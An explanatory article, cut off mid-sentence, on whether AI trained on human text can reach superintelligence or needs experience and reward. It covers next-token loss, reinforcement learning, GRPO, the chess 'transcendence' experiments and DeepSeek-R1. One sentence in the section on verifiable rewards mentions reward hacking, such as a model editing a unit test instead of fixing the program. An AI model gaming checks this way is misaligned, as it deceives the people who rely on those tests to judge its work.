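# Can AI trained on human data reach superintelligence, or does it need experience and reward?

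## What pretraining, reward and experience mean, and what the dispute is about

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting text that people wrote. In further training, they attempt tasks and receive scores for their attempts. AI researchers disagree over whether systems built this way can reach superintelligence, the ability to outperform large groups of human experts across nearly all cognitive work. Some expect they can. Others hold that a machine has to learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions, perhaps with a body, and a few regard training on human text as a handicap.

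In this debate, "human data" means the text, images, code, demonstrations and ratings that people produce and developers use to train a model. "Experience" means data that records what a system did and what happened next.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The larger models in *K2-Horizon*, an openly documented family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens (K2 Team, 2026).

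In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model is given the start of the sentence "She filled the kettle and made a pot of tea," up to "a pot of," and assigns probabilities to only three possible next words. A real model spreads some probability over its whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows.

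| Word that follows in the text | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| coffee | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| soup | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The text has "tea", so the loss is 0.36. The training program then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that would have made "tea" more probable, and does the same at every other position. Over a text of *N* tokens the quantity to minimise is the average

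$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the true token at position *t*.

Suppose that of 100 people who begin a sentence this way, 70 continue with tea, 20 with coffee and 10 with soup. The model in the table has an average loss of 0.80 on their sentences. A more confident model, with 0.90 on tea, 0.08 on coffee and 0.02 on soup, has a lower loss when the word is tea, but its average is 0.97. A model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies. It therefore lowers its loss by accurately predicting what people write, including their mistakes, and the loss has no term for whether the words are true or useful.

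### How developers train a model in 2026

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, trains a model on this prediction task using a very large body of text. The K2 Team trained their largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues a text with more text of the same kind and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

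Pretraining data no longer come only from people. Some are synthetic, meaning that a model or a program generated them. The K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, including rewrites and worked solutions. But a language model that writes such material has learned from human text, so synthetic data are not fully independent of human data.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. (Some developers call an intermediate stage mid-training, which in *K2-Horizon* means the same prediction task on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens.) Post-training usually includes imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. The loss is calculated as in the kettle sentence, but only over the tokens of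 the response, as *SLAI T-Rex* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system with scores instead of examples. The system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, a number that measures how well it did. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the policy is the set of token probabilities shaped by earlier training, and a trial is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.

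In reinforcement learning (RL), the model is no longer given the right word at each position, only a single score at the end of each attempt. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the training of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that its reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. Working out which steps deserve credit for the score is an old difficulty in RL. Another is that a policy that never succeeds at a task has no success to reinforce.

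People were the first main source of reward for chatbots. In RL from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. This takes a lot of human labour. For V4, DeepSeek's engineers dropped the separate reward model and had the language model grade answers against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. Direct preference optimisation also skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses this method between imitation and RL.

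Developers use a verifiable reward when an automatic test can check the answer, such as a proof checker or a unit test (a small program that checks whether another program behaves correctly). The K2 Team used RL to train five versions of their largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each version worked in an environment such as a code sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and received a score for the outcome. The team then merged the five into one model and finished with another round of imitation to close the gaps.

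*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's gains to a larger and more varied supply of synthetic data and practice environments with checkable outcomes, and none to new algorithms. This is the developers' own attribution, but it shows where they now spend their effort. The checks are vulnerable to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when a model edits the unit test instead of repairing the program.

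A model's performance also depends partly on how much computation it uses to answer a question. DeepSeek-V4 has three settings, ranging from an immediate answer to very long written deliberation, which its engineers produced by penalising length differently during RL. When allowed to deliberate longer, the smaller V4 model comes close to the larger one on reasoning tasks but still trails it on tests of knowledge. Deliberation does not change the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Continual learning, in which use changes the system lastingly, is not part of the standard recipe.

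### How much of the training is still pretraining

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and later revised, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state that over the past year mid- and post-training "have started to match and overtake" pretraining as the most compute-intensive parts of the process, but they give no figures. The figures that open projects have published suggest the opposite. Pretraining took most of the compute for *K2-Horizon*. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for the shared base, which already includes a first round of imitation, and about 97,000, or 8 percent of the total, for the later post-training of the reasoning version. These numbers leave out experiments and failed runs, which made up over 91 percent of all GPU-hours in each post-training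 stage, compared with 68.5 percent in pretraining.

Both accounts may be right. The largest laboratories have far more compute than the Allen Institute, and a scaling law (a fitted curve that relates compute to performance) in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) implies that the best share of compute for RL rises as total compute grows. But that extrapolation covers models of 20 million to 2 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The DeepMind statement also includes mid-training, which can be plain next-token prediction, so it does not establish that training on reward now uses more compute than prediction.

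The International AI Safety Report found that developers increasingly seek improvements in post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. How much of their compute goes to post-training is a separate matter.

### Learning without human examples

RL needs no language model and, in some settings, no human data. In self-play, copies of a system act as its opponents or set its tasks, so the difficulty rises as the system improves. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go this way.

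Unlike board games, most real-world activities have no built-in scoring. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in RL, use the term grounded reward for a reward measured from an action's effects in the world rather than from a person's prior judgement of it. For example, the reward for a planting plan is grounded if it is based on the harvest, but not if it is the mark an agronomist gives after reading the plan. Grounded and verifiable rewards overlap only partly. A proof checker can check a proof in seconds without involving anything outside the computer, while a harvest takes a season.

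Some researchers also want embodiment, meaning sensors and a physical or simulated body to act with. Others emphasize a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, including after the system's own actions. An agent with a good world model can simulate an action before taking it, which should reduce the number of real trials it needs.

That number matters because machines are poor at sample efficiency, the ability to learn something from little data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts how its writer passed a Florida driving test as a teenager after 50 hours of supervised driving. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because she already had years of experience seeing and moving and a brain shaped by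 evolution, but nobody thinks this explains the whole gap.

### What would count as superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They use "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task people care about, even if the experts spent ten years on that one task with the technology of 2010. The system would need perhaps a tenth of that time.

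Superintelligence is broader than superhuman skill in one domain. AlphaGo beat the best Go players, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biochemist could by hand, but neither is superintelligent. A language model that proves theorems mathematicians had failed to prove isn't superintelligent either, unless it does comparably well in other domains.

The definition also allows one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would not be superintelligent. This complicates the dispute more than its participants tend to admit, because a proof that human data limit any single model to human level would not show that they limit the collective.

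### Three claims and four positions

People who argue about whether human data is enough are often arguing about different claims. "Enough" may mean that pretraining alone suffices, so that a big enough predictor of human text would become superintelligent, or that pretraining followed by RL suffices. People who say human data is not enough may mean only that something is missing, or they may be making the much stronger claim that human data is unnecessary or harmful.

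Evidence on one of these claims often has little bearing on the others. AlphaZero learned Go without human games, which shows that human data is unnecessary for Go, but not whether a language model trained by RL can become superintelligent. If pretraining alone fails, human data isn't necessarily harmful, since RL might supply what is missing. Human data could also be unnecessary but still useful, because a developer who accepts that a route without it exists can still prefer to start from text because it is quicker.

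Few researchers now defend the claim that pretraining alone suffices. Genewein and colleagues reject it for both AGI and superintelligence, and say that many others have done so before them. Their report does include a theoretical argument in favour of prediction, according to which a large enough predictor, trained with the loss above on broad enough data, approximates an ideal predictor of any computable sequence. But even under that argument, planning and decision-making must be added to make the predictor a general agent. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work helped to make the case for scale, now speaks of a return to an "age of research". The developers of K2-Horizon, DeepSeek-V4, Instella-MoE and Olmo 3 all followed pretraining with imitation and RL.

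The doubts extend to pretraining followed by RL, at least in its present form. Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods, including RL and computation at the time of use, will not reach even AGI without additions such as continual learning. They think developers may be able to add these piece by piece. Defenders of the current approach can then count almost any later addition as part of it, which makes their claim rather flexible. However, Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

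Four positions recur in the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that predicting human text is harder than writing it, so the task does not limit a model to human ability. He does not claim that pretraining will surpass that level in practice. The large laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, start from human data and then train by reward. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Axios in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that his forecast of AGI within four years or sooner reflects growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. Silver and Sutton argue in their "Era of Experience" paper that agents must come to learn mainly from their own experience, because human data can take them only so far. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now founder of the startup AMI Labs, holds that human-level AI needs world models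 learned from sensory data and action, and that bigger language models will not provide them.

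## The case that predicting human text can surpass the people who wrote it

In the spring of 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Eliezer Yudkowsky both argued that a model could learn to write better than the people whose text it is trained on, even though pretraining rewards it for matching what they write, mistakes included. Other researchers have since tested parts of the argument in small experiments.

### Modelling the causes of a text

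In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever thought it could surpass it. To predict the next token well, he said, a model has to understand the reality that led someone to write it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well enough must have learned a lot about how these produce behaviour. It might then be able to extrapolate from ordinary people to what an imaginary person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do.

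Earlier that month he had made the first half of this argument to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network which compresses the statistics of text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it.

The second half is more of a leap. Someone who has watched ten thousand amateur chess games might imitate any of the players convincingly and still have little idea what a grandmaster would do. Sutskever hedged at this point, telling Patel that the extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". (He said this well before he began to speak of a new "age of research".)

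### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. To write "8633, 89, 97", a person picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

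A list of hashes and their inputs is also easier to write than to predict. A hash function turns any text into a short scrambled string. Computing the string is quick, but cryptographers design the function so that recovering the text from it is infeasible. If the list puts each hash before its input, anyone can write it, but no known method can predict the inputs from the hashes.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write down an experiment's result after seeing it, but a model that has read only the methods section has to predict it. A reporter describes yesterday's events without having had to predict them. People also spend hours polishing a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

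Yudkowsky similarly argues that predicting which error someone will make takes more insight than making it, and that an actress who correctly guesses and performs a character's errors isn't as error-prone as the character. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* restates the argument to counter the common belief that a model can't become smarter than the smartest person whose writing it was trained on.

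Yudkowsky also claimed that the training task is harder than being a human, and readers objected. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the comparison confused, because human brains also predict their sensory input and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea that an AI trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. This narrower argument is hard to fault, because a model at human level can still lower its loss by becoming more capable.

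Another commenter saw no reason to think that present architectures could ever predict that well, since a perfect predictor would have to break common encryption. Yudkowsky concedes that a GPT won't factor large numbers. His examples show that predicting better than humans would still lower the loss, but the hash list also shows that training may have no way to produce such predictions.

### Learning human skills and running them better

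Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a more ordinary route in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A model could learn general reasoning skills from people and then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. Students surpass their teachers this way. IBM's Deep Blue looked ahead through possible chess moves, as its programmers did when they played, but much faster and more accurately. AlphaGo learned from many human games before it beat the best human players.

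Deep Blue ran a search that engineers had designed, and AlphaGo added search and self-play to what it had learned from human games, so neither is an example of prediction surpassing people by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that modern language models are "not quite there yet", although a note on the same page mentions early signs of novel mathematical work. The models behind such results have usually also been trained with RL, so they are poor evidence about prediction alone.

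### A chess model that outplays its sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied prediction without search or reward. They trained small models of 50 million parameters to predict the next characters in records of chess games from Lichess, a free chess server. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had cut-offs of 1300 and 1500. The records contained each game's moves and result, but the models received no rules, board, player ratings or reward for winning.

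The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three difficulty levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives a figure nearer 1450 for the 1000 model. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent scores about 95 percent of the points. But 1500 is still a modest rating, and the 1000 model would lose more games than it won against the lowest level of Stockfish.

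The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. In the usual form, a temperature $\tau$ changes the probability $p_i$ of option *i* to

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1. The models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, with the best results at 0.001.

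Suppose three chess players face a position in which a rook move is best. Each finds it 40 percent of the time. In the other 60 percent, the first player pushes a pawn, the second moves a knight and the third gives a pointless check with the queen. A model that imitates all three perfectly gives the rook move a probability of 40 percent and each blunder 20 percent. The rook move is therefore the model's most likely move, although each player's most likely move is a blunder. The upper row of the table shows the effect of lowering the temperature. In the lower row, all three players make the same blunder, pushing the pawn.

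| Players' mistakes | Right move at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.25 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes a different blunder | 40% | 57% | 84% | 100% |
| All make the same blunder | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote. It removes mistakes that differ from player to player and makes a shared mistake permanent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator gains nothing without this sharpening, provided that every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer. Its expected reward *R* is then the average of the rewards of the *k* experts, and an average cannot exceed the best of them:

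$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

In the real games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it for each position, from 37.8 to about 40 percent. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment, and that different players make different blunders.

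The 1500 model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from were too alike. They think a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, whereas many 1500-rated players share the errors that separate them from 2000-rated players. They measured how widely players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety at each higher cut-off. This gives their explanation some support, but the measurement leaves out most middle-game positions because they occur only once in the data. The two models that did surpass their sources both stopped near 1500, so the limit may also come from how well a small model can play without seeing the board.

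Low temperature also helped several ordinary language models on a reading-comprehension test, but the experiment did not show that they outperformed the people who wrote the answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Choosing the right expert and combining several

A majority vote fails when most people share a misconception. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish denoising, as in the chess experiment, from skill selection and skill generalisation, two other ways an imitator can beat its sources. They took a realistic network of facts, replaced all the names with fictional ones, and simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about what they believed. They then trained language models on the paragraphs and had the models complete facts.

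In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model got over 80 percent right at temperature 0 but stayed close to the experts' level at temperature 1.

Selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Laypeople may share a wrong belief about contract law, but lawyers write more about contracts, so the likeliest continuation of a legal text is a lawyer's. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that the imitator can beat both only if

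$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here *r* is how well each expert answers a question, *g* is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and the average is over the test questions. Experts who write more about a question must therefore tend to answer it better. In the experiments, each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when enough experts kept to their subjects.

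The condition fails on some subjects. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives the example of astrology, where the most prolific writers are believers. When he asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as though they were facts.

A model can generalise to questions that no expert can answer alone. Suppose one expert knows which town a singer comes from and another knows which river runs through that town. A model that has learned from both might name the river in the singer's home town. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing from simple statistical shortcuts. It had been trained on 80,000 examples that combined two facts, but in each example a single expert knew both. Rewording the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the score to 37 percent.

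Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy above 60 percent. Once it has written the town's name, the problem becomes one of selection, because each of the two facts is known to at least one expert. Without that step, the gain is small for a task that needs only two facts. This is also the only one of the three experiments in which no expert knew the answer. The taxonomy doesn't cover what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which presumably includes forming new scientific concepts.

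### Whether a perfect predictor would only reproduce the corpus

The main objection to this argument is that a perfect predictor reproduces the distribution of its training text, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. Given the prompt "The cheapest way to build a fusion power station is", the likely continuation on today's internet is that engineers are still working on it. Even if a model contained a workable design, printing it would be a poor prediction of what people write.

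Changing the prompt doesn't easily solve this. Almost any present-day page that claims to come from an engineering textbook of 2070 is fiction, so a good predictor would continue it as fiction. Imitation learning on questions and answers trains the model to imitate a helpful author instead of the average internet author, but the helpful author still doesn't know how to build the power station.

The objection is weaker for prompts outside the corpus, because training adjusts a model's probabilities only on text in the corpus. Sutskever's question about a person wiser than anyone on record may have no counterpart there. If so, the model has no frequencies to match, and its answer depends on how it generalises. Sutskever could therefore be right about such a prompt even if the corpus holds nothing superhuman. But training doesn't guarantee this, because no example corrected how the model represents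 a superhumanly wise person. The 34 percent that Abreu and colleagues measured is a fair indication of how partial such generalisation can be.

Real models are also imperfect predictors, and developers don't have to sample from them according to their predicted probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the chess models behaved much as the objection implies. At low temperature, they stopped reproducing the distribution of moves in their data and played better than anyone whose games were in it.

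Departing from the corpus can also make a model worse. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, following an argument by Yann LeCun, pointed out that a model generating text has to build on its own output. If it wrongly writes that a chess queen has been captured, it continues as if that were true, and the errors accumulate. Another commenter replied that people also make such mistakes and go back to fix them. Today's reasoning models make very long attempts at problems, which suggests that accumulating errors don't have to ruin the result, though much of the models' ability to sustain these attempts comes from RL.

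The objection is weakest for text that records something outside human minds. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. Suppose a model trained on text from before 1602 had to predict each position of Mars in his journal. Brahe's understanding would not limit its accuracy, because the planet's motion determined the numbers. A corpus can therefore contain information that none of its authors had.

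A model can evidently predict accurately without finding the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned from 10 million sequences of planetary orbits and predicted future paths accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. The model could predict positions, which is all the Brahe example requires, but it lacked what Newton added, a law that also applies to other problems. This result from one transformer doesn't settle what larger ones would learn.

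A model that had found a pattern unknown to science might not use it when answering a question. Cunningham compares the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the opening "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A good predictor should answer the question as a contemporary astronomer would, but complete the observation according to the true pattern. A researcher could similarly prompt a model to complete the results section of an experiment that nobody has run. However, the model would be predicting what a published paper would report, which can be distorted by fraud, error and journals' preference for positive findings.

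A fixed body of text may also fit several explanations equally well. Someone with a laboratory could run an experiment to decide between them, but a model in pretraining gets only the evidence people happened to write down. Even a perfect predictor would have this limit.

### How far beyond the demonstrators

Cunningham distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". A model may make smaller errors than the average person, than the averaged answer of a crowd, or than the best single person. His most demanding standard, "super-strong", requires it to beat whichever person does best on each question. A model can meet the first three standards by averaging out noise and combining what specialists know. To meet the last, it has to infer answers that lie between what different people know, start from better assumptions about which patterns to expect, or put into words knowledge that people use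 but can't state. Cunningham had not found a clear question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

Superintelligence is a higher standard still, because it means surpassing large groups of experts. Such a group can already do much of what the imitators did. A committee of 1000-rated chess players voting on every move would also remove its members' individual blunders, and a group of specialists can pass a legal question to its lawyer. Speed might make up some of the difference, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but only if the models have first learned the experts' skills reliably.

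Imitation therefore doesn't strictly limit a model to the skill of the average demonstrator, or even of the best one on a given task. The experiments give much less reason to think that prediction alone can surpass what all the demonstrators could do together.

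## The case for starting from human data and then training by reward

The large laboratories expect pretraining to give a model broad knowledge and sensible first attempts at a task, which RL can then improve. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel summarises their bet that if a model practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments, it will learn to solve problems in general. This would include learning to keep working for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity.

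Some developers make this case themselves. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its model Kimi K2 in 2025, it claimed that pretraining supplies the priors (what a model expects before it tries a task) that make exploration in RL tractable. Rewards, it said, then free the model "from the limits of human data". The company's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends this method to images, with pretraining and RL on text and vision together. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that pretrained models already have substantial potential for reasoning. They say that unlocking it depends more on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation than on human annotation. They expect machines trained this way to surpass people wherever a checker can judge the result.

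### Why RL needs a head start

RL can reinforce only the successes that occur. Suppose a model must write a 200-token program using a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible sequences. Even if 10³⁰⁰ of them were correct programs, a model that picked tokens at random would earn a reward on average once in 10⁷⁰⁰ attempts, which is far more attempts than any computer could make.

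A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is bad at the task but close enough for RL to work. To succeed that often on a 200-token answer, it must choose an acceptable token about 96.6 percent of the time on average, because 0.966²⁰⁰ is about 0.001. If each training step allows 512 attempts, the model succeeds about once every two steps. Rewards become more frequent as it improves. At a success rate of one in ten, 512 attempts produce about 51 successes.

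Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They define the coverage coefficient

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the probability that the best attainable model gives to answer *y* on question *x*, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability. Roughly, *C* is the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one appears by chance, so it is about 1,000 in the example. The number of samples that any algorithm in their framework needs is at least of the order of

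$$\min\{C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from the base model. Cleverer exploration can reduce how many answers need checking, but it can't avoid this cost in computation. The proof covers a simplified class of models. Under further assumptions, a learner that explores step by step needs less, because the base model then has to make each good next token reasonably likely instead of the whole answer.

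The theorem doesn't require the prior to come from people. In Go, even a game between two random players ends with a winner, so AlphaZero could earn rewards without training on human games. Random attempts earn rewards this reliably in few other tasks, and human text is the broadest source of sensible first attempts that developers have.

A prior copied from too few examples can also keep RL from discovering useful actions. If a person uses a certain grip in 5 percent of the demonstrations they give a robot, there is a 36 percent chance that the grip never appears in a set of 20. A robot that copied such a set exactly would never try the grip, so RL on the robot's own attempts couldn't discover that it works. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that standard imitation can fail in this way. They instead trained robots to vary their actions more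 where demonstrations were sparse, and RL then brought larger improvements than it did after standard imitation, in simulation and on real robots.

It is less clear how strong the prior must be. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's first attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on a mathematics test, while models of 32 billion and more improved substantially. But another 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 percent on the same test after RL, compared with 7.9 percent for its conventionally post-trained version, so relevant knowledge may partly make up for smaller size. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found in *RL Excursions during Pre-training* that RL substantially improved reasoning even when applied after only a quarter of pretraining.

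Pretraining also gives a model far more information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. A reward for right or wrong carries at most one bit for a whole attempt. If attempts average 10,000 tokens, as they did for Olmo 3, RL provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less. Generating an attempt also takes more compute than processing existing text, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out. This comparison is a good reason to pretrain first, but it is a poor measure of what RL adds because it gives the same weight to a bit about a writer's choice of synonym as to a bit about whether a program works.

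### How one RL method works

DeepSeek trained its R1 models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the current model writes a group of answers, and a program scores them. Suppose the question is a competition problem whose answer is 204, and 4 of 16 attempts end with 204. Those four receive a reward of 1 and the other twelve receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 0.433. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

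$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The advantage sets how strongly the training program raises or lowers the probability of an answer's tokens.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
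|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reinforce | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to discourage |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, and a question that the model always or never solves has no effect. This is another reason the base model must succeed occasionally. With a success rate of one in 1,000, only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one.

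The full objective limits how far the model moves:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

*G* is the size of the group, and $\rho_i$ is the probability the model now gives answer *i* divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as probable does not raise the objective further. The last term penalises distance from a reference copy of the model. During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek's engineers replaced this copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point.

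GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains useless steps, the update reinforces them too, and useful steps gain more than useless ones only over many groups. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That prediction is difficult when the model may later revise its work. In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is saving memory and computation.

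### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from reward

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers started with a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped imitation because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could explore. They used a template to prompt the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. It received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for following the required format. Neither depended on the quality of the reasoning. In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each.

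Guo and colleagues report that the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. (These figures are from the *Nature* version; the earlier preprint gave a lower score for single answers.) The average human contestant scored far below this. During training, the model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives, although this stage of training included no examples of such behavior.

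"No human demonstrations" describes only the RL stage. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers say this training let the model generate plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. It is therefore disputed whether RL added abilities or made existing ones more reliable. Ord attributes most of the early reasoning models' gain to the longer reasoning that RL made productive.

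R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. After imitating thousands of conversational examples, the model scored 59.0 percent on AIME 2024. RL on reasoning tasks raised the score to 74.0 percent, and the finished R1 reached 79.8 percent. It also solved 75 percent of the problems on AIME 2025, which came out after its training, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain that score.

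### Why errors accumulate in copied behaviour

RL also addresses a weakness of imitation. For example, a car might learn to steer by copying recordings of a careful driver who always stays in the middle of the road. If the car drifts towards the verge, it has no example of what to do there, so its next action is likely to be worse.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar situations, and a mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. Over a task of *T* steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

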